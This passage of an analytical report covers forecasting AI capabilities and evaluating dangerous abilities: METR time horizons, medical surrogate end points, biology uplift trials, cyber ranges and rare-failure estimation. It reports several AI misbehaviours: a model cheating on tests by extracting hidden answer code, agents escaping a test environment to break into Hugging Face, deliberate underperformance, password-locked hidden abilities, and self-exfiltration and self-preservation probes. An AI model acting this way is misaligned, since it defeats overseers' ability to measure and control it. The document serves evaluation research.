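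METR (2026) also replaced its test suite in January, two months after the forecast. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one. METR's March correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%, so the increase due to the new tasks may be anywhere from a quarter to a half. If the bound had risen in the same proportion, it would have been about 17 to 21 hours. OpenAI's models would then stay within it by a wider margin, and it would be unclear whether Mythos Preview exceeded it.

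Both suites could also measure horizons only up to a limit. In November 2025, METR estimated the longest horizon the old suite could measure by taking, for each task, the results of the model that had done best on it. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven faulty tasks excluded. The bound was therefore close to the longest horizon the suite was known to be able to measure. The replacement suite helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

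Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. METR counts a run as a failure if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. Counting those runs as successes raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only slightly, to 3 hours 50 minutes, but raised GPT-5.4's to about 13 hours, just under the bound. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours under the standard rule and more than 270 hours when cheating runs counted as successes. METR's standard rule is sensible, but the score does not show whether a model that cheated on a task could have done it honestly.

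### How much a held bound proves

An upper bound that holds once is weak evidence for the method behind it. Suppose one method produces bounds that hold 97.5% of the time and another produces bounds that hold 70% of the time. Both will probably pass a single test, so a pass favours the better method by only 1.4 to 1, while a failure would favour the worse one by 12 to 1. METR's bound was low enough to be informative, since it was only about 1.5 times what four-month doubling would have produced. A limit of 1,000 hours would also have held, but it would have been too high to be informative.

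When a result breaks the bound, the cause might be bad luck, faster growth than expected, a wrong starting horizon or a change in the test. Only bad luck is consistent with the method working as intended. The other causes need different fixes, so it helps if the forecaster records the growth rate and the starting horizon separately and can check each later.

METR's six-month limit seems wise in hindsight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. Extending the old bound to September, when OpenAI released Astra, with a doubling every four months would have given about 30 hours. The new measurements use longer tasks,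 so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Astra would probably have exceeded the extended bound.

### Where extrapolation from scores breaks

The bootstrap assumes that future growth will resemble some mixture of past growth. It covers uncertainty about how fast models improved, but not the possibility that the rate will change. *METR Time Horizons* describes one such change, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year.

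Progress may also be speeding up inside the companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months. If horizons sped up in the same proportion as METR's estimate, they would grow 8-fold in six months, with a range of about 4-fold to 23-fold. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range. Much of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

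When a model is trained to do well on a benchmark, its score is no longer a reliable guide to the ability being tested. METR suspected that SWE-bench Verified was quite similar to tasks on which OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly. *Prescriptive Scaling* looked for this effect on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by checking whether models released after the problems became public did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The test would also have missed any training that improved both scores together.

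A single ability number works only while a model's different skills rise together, as they did when developers improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones. Reinforcement learning can raise one skill without raising the others. Suppose a new model has an ability of 3 in mathematics and 2 in software. A forecaster using the average, 2.5, would expect it to solve half the tasks of difficulty 2.5 in each field. With a slope of 1, it would solve 62% of the mathematics tasks and 38% of the software tasks. A forecaster can reduce this error by keeping a separate score for each field, as Epoch does, but each score is then less certain because it rests on fewer benchmarks.

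Item-response models also share a weakness with ladders of small runs. If every model so far has failed a task, the scores do not show how far the task's difficulty exceeds the best model's ability.

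## Stand-in tests for harms too dangerous to measure

A perfect forecast of a model's test score would not show how much harm the model could do. Even with a finished model, developers cannot recruit volunteers to make a dangerous virus with its help and count how many succeed. They instead use stand-in tests, such as questions about laboratory work or a break-in on a simulated network, and assume that the results carry over to real-world harm. Medical researchers have used stand-ins for much longer and can check them against what happens to patients, and the stand-ins have often failed those checks.

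### What makes a substitute valid

A trial of a new heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years before enough of them die to show whether the drug saves lives. Researchers save time by measuring a *surrogate end point*, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that the drug's effect on this measurement has to predict its effect on survival, which it may not do even if patients with better readings live longer.

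Heart-rhythm drugs are the classic example of a stand-in test failing. After a heart attack, some people develop extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and such rhythm disturbances are associated with an almost fourfold risk of dying from heart complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year in the United States took them, although nobody had yet tested whether they prevented deaths.

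The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already had a good result on the stand-in. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, when 33 patients on those drugs had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

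Several other stand-ins would also have failed to show the danger. Fainting, non-fatal rhythm problems and the need for a pacemaker or bypass surgery were about equally common in both groups. Only the death count showed the difference, and the investigators could not explain what caused it.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a condition that a valid substitute should meet. The substitute must predict the outcome, and once you know a patient's reading, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell you nothing more about the outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for judging substitutes, gives the formal version, which in words is

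risk of the outcome, given the reading and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given the reading alone

The CAST drugs did not meet this condition. Flecainide suppressed patients' extra heartbeats, but those patients were in more danger than patients on placebo, whose extra beats went untreated.

A drug can improve the reading and still kill people. Suppose 8% of untreated patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few, and a drug reduces every patient's extra beats from many to few. If Prentice's condition holds, the death rate falls from 8% to 2%. But if the drug also adds 9 percentage points of risk in some other way, the death rate rises to 11%. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the heart-rhythm drugs as a notable example.

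Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a substitute measure can fail. It may track a harmless by-product of the disease. The disease may do harm by several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one the measure tracks. The treatment may work by a route the measure misses, so that an effective drug appears not to work. The fourth, which they consider the most important, is that the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease.

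A substitute measure such as cholesterol can predict the effect of one treatment on deaths but not that of another. Across 50 trials of mostly older treatments, including diets and hormones, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A substitute is therefore valid only for particular treatments as well as a particular disease, and researchers can identify those treatments only by comparing many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that substitutes usually predict which patients will do better, but less often predict which treatments will.

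This is a problem for anyone who tests AI models, because each new model is like a new drug. A test that tracked the danger from one generation of models might not track it for the next, which may help its users in a different way. A medical researcher who doubts a substitute measure can run the full trial, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities must not run the equivalent trial.

### Predicting toxicity from molecular structure

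Regulators of chemicals sometimes accept a calculation in place of a test. Medicines contain trace impurities left over from manufacture, and some of these can damage DNA. The usual check is the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria exposed to a chemical and is itself a stand-in for cancer in people. But chemists often cannot isolate enough of an impurity to test it, so since 2014 an international guideline called ICH M7 has let companies predict the Ames result from the impurity's molecular structure.

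*Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) describes the procedure, in which a company runs two kinds of program. One applies expert-written rules about molecular fragments that tend to react with DNA. The other uses patterns found in a large collection of past Ames results. If neither gives a warning, the company can treat the impurity as harmless to DNA without testing it. If they disagree, an expert has to review the case or a laboratory has to run the test. For an impurity that looks mutagenic, the usual limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, which is meant to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below one in 100,000.

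The programs have to meet five principles that the OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, adopted in 2004. As listed in the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a precise statement of the target quantity
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce its predictions
3. a defined domain of applicability, which is what engineers would call a domain of validity
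4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its own data and how well it predicts new data
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

The third principle exists because these models are simplifications. The OECD says they predict reliably only for certain types of structure, property and mechanism. Even a good model can therefore give a bad prediction for a particular substance, and the 2023 framework adds four checks on every prediction: the input must be correct, the substance must lie inside the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulator's purpose. European Union law sets similar conditions and also requires adequate documentation, according to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*.

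To decide whether a substance is inside the domain, an assessor compares it with the chemicals used to build the model. The assessor might check whether its physical properties fall within the range covered by those chemicals and whether they contain the same fragments. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* adds other measures, such as the distance to the most similar known chemicals. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor normally discards the prediction. If it is near the edge, the decision depends on further evidence, such as how accurate the model was for similar substances.

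An unfamiliar fragment matters most when the program gives no warning, because the program's data may not cover that fragment. The drug candidate LUNA18 belongs to a class of molecules much larger than most of those in the programs' data. *Considerations for the genotoxicity assessment of middle size peptide drugs* reports that neither kind of program gave a warning about LUNA18, but that its backbone lay outside the range of chemicals covered by one of them. A company that looked only at the two clean results would have greatly overestimated the evidence of safety.

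Honma puts the average accuracy of many of these programs at about 85%, which is less impressive when compared with a baseline. Two international challenges asked teams to predict unpublished Ames results, so the forecasts were blind, although the organisers of the first released each round's answers before the next. Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, points out that 85.5% of the 12,140 chemicals in the first challenge were not mutagenic. A program that called every chemical safe would therefore have been 85.5% accurate while missing every mutagen.

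*An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* reports that programs that predict mutagenicity from chemical structure caught about 57% of the mutagens on average, and correctly cleared 78% to 84% of the other chemicals. A chemical cleared by one program had about an 8% chance of being a mutagen, compared with 14.5% for a chemical picked at random. If two programs both cleared it and their errors were unrelated, the chance would drop to about 5%. But programs that have learned from much the same data will tend to miss the same mutagens, so the chance is probably between 5% and 8%. The Ames test is also imperfect, and laboratories that run it on the same chemical agree only about 80% of the time.

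The predictions are worse for unfamiliar chemicals. *AmesNet* (2026) reports that models in the challenges had an average catch rate of only 46% on novel chemicals. The paper promotes its own model, for which it claims 72%, so it may overstate the weakness of the others. Uesawa found that models which declined to predict more of the chemicals tended to do better on the rest, though the relationship was fairly weak. This is some evidence for keeping models within their domain, though doing so sends more chemicals to the laboratory.

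The chemists could work this out because they had thousands of outcomes to compare with the predictions. There are only a few experiments on dangerous uses of AI, and they measure safer versions of the harm.

### Knowledge tests and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the main stand-ins for biological danger. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model, human experts scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images. Those are only 107 of the 279 questions in the version the report describes, and they don't test the ability to read images, which is a large part of practical laboratory work. Götting and colleagues, who published the test in 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole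 test and virologists scored 22.1%. One might conclude that a beginner with o3 has a better adviser than most experts would be.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such an adviser helps with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks, without teaching them how. The tasks used a harmless research virus and together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence.

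The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. Before the results were in, subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) predicted how many participants would complete the core sequence.

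| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the other group. The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate and had also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI.

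The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to reveal much about small or moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that the models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the chance of success or raised it. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

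These results seem to show a modest benefit, much smaller than the test scores would suggest. The participants' experience helps explain why. Experts write the questions in a knowledge test, so the model gets a precise question in the right vocabulary, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

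These are the failures that Fleming and DeMets describe, in a new setting. Confident errors are a side effect of the model that a knowledge score only partly measures. The score also does not measure some of the model's benefits, since the AI group started more of the tasks, and someone who starts a task is more likely to finish it. Two models with the same score could differ in both their confident errors and these benefits.

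The laboratory trial is also a stand-in, and its result could be wrong in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so real life would be harder. But they were beginners working alone for eight weeks, with four hours of training in how to use the models. A skilled group with more time might get much more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28.

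Measuring how danger changes as test scores rise would take a series of trials with models of different strengths, like the cholesterol trials. Each trial takes months of laboratory work, and developers usually replace their models before the results are out.

### Benchmarks and working programmers

Software is useful for checking how well benchmarks stand in for real work, because researchers can safely measure both. METR did this in early 2025, when the best models were solving about 64% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%.

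METR then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks of the same kind and looked for reasons in the code itself. A benchmark would score the code by the projects' automatic tests, which it passed 38% of the time. But none of it was good enough to merge without further work, because it lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or did not meet the project's standards.

The sixteen programmers in METR's trial were an unusual group because they worked on their own projects, and other programmers have gained more from AI. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues gave some of about 4,900 developers, chosen at random, an AI assistant that completes code. Those with access finished about 26% more tasks, even though the assistant was far less capable than the models in METR's trial. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the programmers and their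 tasks as well as on the model, and a benchmark score contains information only about the model.

Better models may have changed METR's result. When METR repeated the experiment with newer models, developers from the first trial appeared to work about 18% faster with AI, although the interval was wide enough to include no effect. METR considered the new figure unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, which would make the measured benefit too small. Higher benchmark scores do seem to have come with more help at work. But in early 2025, a forecaster who had only the benchmark would have got the direction of the effect wrong for these developers.

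### Simulated networks

Evaluators often test hacking ability on a *cyber range*, a practice network of computers with planted weaknesses. An AI agent starts with little or no access and tries to reach a goal, such as a protected file, by breaking into one machine after another. A range is more realistic than the separate exercises in Cybench because the agent has to find its own way through many connected steps and remember what it has learned.

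Like those exercises, though, a range has a known solution and often no defenders, so the agent can be noisy without being shut out. Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to reach its goal, and each action on a real network has a 1% chance of alerting someone who will shut it out. The agent would get through unnoticed only about 13% of the time, even if it always succeeded on the range.

Other omissions make the range understate the danger. Criminals can try thousands of companies and need only the weakest, so a success rate of 1% per target is a serious threat. A range tests one target, often only a few times. It also scores an agent on finding planted weaknesses of known kinds, and may give no credit for discovering a new weakness in widely used software, which could give attackers access to many networks at once. Live systems do not always stop an agent. OpenAI's agents escaped their test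 environment and broke into Hugging Face. That incident proves that such a break-in can happen, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many comparable attempts have failed.

A cyber range would be a better substitute for a real network if it included defenders, monitoring software and ordinary traffic. To measure the improvement, evaluators would need to compare results on the range with results on real networks. Companies already hire human experts to attack their systems with permission, and an agent could attempt the same jobs under close supervision. Evaluators could then check how well the range predicted the agent's results. However, companies that agree to this may be better defended than most, and supervision would keep the agent from trying its most harmful options.

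### When the evaluator gets too little out of the model

A test can also understate danger because the evaluator used the model badly, which researchers call *under-elicitation*. The evaluator may have written poor prompts, given the model too few attempts or failed to give it a tool that an attacker would have. The effect can be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about half as many SWE-bench Verified problems in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold as it did in the best public scaffold.

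Refusals have a similar effect. If a model declines half the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, its low score reflects its tendency to refuse more than its capability. Someone who stole the model's weights could train the refusals away. Evaluators therefore try to obtain a version without refusals, as Hong and colleagues did when they arranged to run their models without filters. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

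The most thorough remedy is to train the model further on the kind of task being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had built to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task often brought the ability out without the password. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone who downloaded the model could try the same. These methods need examples of good performance or a way to score attempts, so they work less well for tasks that nobody on the evaluator's team can do.

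In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped. Yet participants who uploaded more images, or used the models more overall, did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues could not tell how much the small size of the benefit was due to the models' limits and how much to the beginners' lack of skill in using them. A third group with help from an expert in using AI models would have helped to separate these causes.

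If a test task is a necessary step in causing the harm, a very low score is good evidence of safety, provided the evaluator tried at least as hard as an attacker would. High scores are harder to interpret, because the remaining steps may be much harder. Biology knowledge tests were more useful when models failed them. Now that models outscore virologists, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, and they could never show how large it is.

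The errors can also offset each other, leaving an evaluator unsure whether the final estimate is too high or too low. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts on a range, but would succeed in 60% with an expert attacker's tools. Its success rate with those tools on real networks would be 10% if the networks stop five out of six of the attacks that work on the range, and 30% if they stop half, so the 20% estimate could be wrong in either direction. The evaluator can reduce the error from weak tools by retesting the agent with better ones, but can reduce the error from using a range only with outcomes on real networks.

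## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Developers can count common misbehaviour in samples of ordinary use. A rare failure may not appear even in a perfectly realistic test, so developers have to work out how often it could happen and still be missed.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

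(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
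| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three times as many trials as there will be uses.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers collect 10,000 answers by giving a model the same 100 prompts 100 times each, they learn a lot about those prompts but little about any others. Even if none of the 100 prompts causes a failure, 3% of all prompts could still cause one.

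Software engineers reached this limit long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate reason for the paper was a requirement that some safety-critical systems have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

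A long clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Ten thousand clean trials give about an even chance that the next ten thousand will be clean, but only a one-in-100,000 chance that the next billion will be. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test. Retraining a model to fix a failure produces a new system, so the count of clean trials starts again at zero.

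### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that answers a dangerous question safely may still have had a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it harmfully. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test can be used to forecast the highest in a much larger one, even if the small test produced no failures.

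The forecast takes five steps.

1. Draw m test queries from the kind of use the model will receive.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. The cheap way is to read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. The expensive way is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability.
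4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line through them, ln(share) = aψ + b. The share is the fraction of test queries that score at least that high, so it is 1/m for the top query, 2/m for the next and so on. The slope, a, is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published paper has a slip in the sign of b in the last formula.

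The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values drawn from many distributions tend to follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assumed this pattern, partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training.

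Suppose the worst of a thousand test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the line falls with a slope of 5.

- The worst query's score is −ln(−ln 0.0001) = −ln(9.21) = −2.22.
- A deployment of a million queries is a thousand times larger, which raises the top score by ln(1,000)/5 = 1.38, to −0.84.
- Converting back, −ln p = e^0.84 = 2.31, so p is about 0.10.

The worst of a million queries should therefore produce the harmful answer about one time in ten. This forecast is sensitive to the slope, which is estimated from only ten points. With a slope of 4, the forecast would be about one in five, and with a slope of 6, about one in 18.

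The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. That chance can be high even when every query looks safe, because small chances add up over many queries.

### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out that information. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case. They tested two Claude models and the pretrained-only version of each.

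For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and calculates the maximum that this curve implies. Ordinary queries dominate such a fit, so it can describe the bulk of the scores well and still get the extremes wrong. The paper reports average errors in powers of ten, which correspond to these typical misses:

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
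|---|---|---|
| Worst query's probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 19 | factor of 333 |

An average error of a factor of 47 can still be useful, because the probabilities vary so much that the paper's plots run down to 10^−40. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the same figure. Elsewhere, the paper gives 72% for its forecasts of the worst query. With most forecasts that close, the average error can be as large as a factor of 47 only if some of the others missed by many orders of magnitude.

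These tests measured the probability of one exact answer, though the same information could be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer in the larger set of queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, their method predicted the crossing three times in four.

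The second group of behaviours was power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere). The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The two methods were about equally good at forecasting averages over groups of questions. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

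The largest gap between test and forecast was about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far because the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked. For each substance, a single model also generated all the queries from a single set of instructions, so they probably resembled one another more than requests from a billion different people would.

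### Why the forecasts usually run high, and when they run low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors of this method come from. In May 2026 they showed that, apart from a remainder, the error in the top score is the sum of three parts:

forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − missed-mode term

The *rank term* comes from fitting a line to a few points. On average, it raises the forecast for nearly any sensible sample size, including the ten points that Jones and colleagues used. This is partly because the formula divides by the slope, so errors in the slope that are equally likely in either direction do not cancel. In the worked example, a slope of 5 raised the score by 1.38. A fitted slope of 4 would raise it by 1.73, which is 0.35 too much, and a fitted slope of 6 would raise it by 1.15, which is only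 0.23 too little.

Jones's results fit this explanation. The method forecasts the score that one query in n exceeds. The worst of n queries has a 63% chance of exceeding that score, so perfect forecasts would have fallen below the actual worst score 63% of the time. In the tests on dangerous information, Jones's forecasts fell below it only 34% of the time, so they tended to be too high, which is the safer error in a safety estimate.

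The *curvature term* is the error from treating a curved tail as a straight line. If very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast is too high. If they become rare more slowly, the curvature offsets some of the upward bias.

The *missed-mode term* is the dangerous one. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual type that makes the model fail nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million will contain about a hundred. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted through them doesn't reflect the unusual type. The forecast will then be far too low, even if the points fit the line perfectly. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving a reaction out of the calculation for Castle Bravo.

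Schwarzer and Niekum also measured features of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, such as the length of the answers and how toxic a classifier judged them to be. The shape of the tail differed greatly between features, and for a single feature it changed with sample size. No standard correction would therefore work for every kind of failure.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits its failures better. At each training step, they divide a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model's weights to reduce

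loss = Σ w_j · (forecast score_j − actual score_j)²

where j runs over the highest-scoring tasks in the deployment set and w_j is the weight given to each. They call this the *forecastability loss*.

Because the forecasts are usually too high, training could reduce this loss by raising the model's actual risk towards them. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by discarding any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task. They also add a penalty meant to preserve the model's ordinary performance.

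In the first of the two experiments, a language model with 600 million parameters was given a secret password and told not to reveal it. Most of the prompts used familiar tricks to extract the password. A few contained strings of text that a search algorithm had optimised against the model, but these were so rare that the small test set almost never included one. Training with the forecastability loss reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, so the error itself fell about eightfold. Training the model directly not to leak passwords reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training made leaks on the worst prompts vastly less likely, but the forecastability loss changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation far less.

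The second experiment used a small program that finds its way across an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding traps. About one layout in 670 was dense with traps. The new loss reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as direct training. Adding a simple correction to the forecasts raised the reduction to 52-fold for the new loss and 26-fold for direct training.

Both experiments were small, and the rare failures in them were artificial. The training pools also contained the same types of rare failure as the final test. The final test used new passwords but the same method of attack, so the experiment does not show that the training would help with a type of attack nobody had thought to include. A developer who knows about a dangerous type of query can add more queries of that type to the test set.

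### Measuring a probability too small to sample

Jones's method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and counting answers is hopeless if the harmful one appears once in 100 million attempts. *Importance sampling* reduces the work by drawing from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the alteration:

P(event) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the event happens, otherwise 0]

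Here x is a sample from the altered distribution, p(x) is its probability under the original distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the event occurs in 500 of 1,000 altered samples, and each of those 500 was 500,000 times less likely under the original distribution. Then each counts as 0.000002 of an event, and the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million attempts to see the event once.

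The altered distribution has to cover every important way the event can happen. If it covers only half of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small models. They gave the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction. They first ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

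The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs likely to trigger the chosen token. The researchers also tried *activation extrapolation*, which does not need to find such an input. The best version records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, for many ordinary inputs. It then splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 records, this gives more than four billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token.

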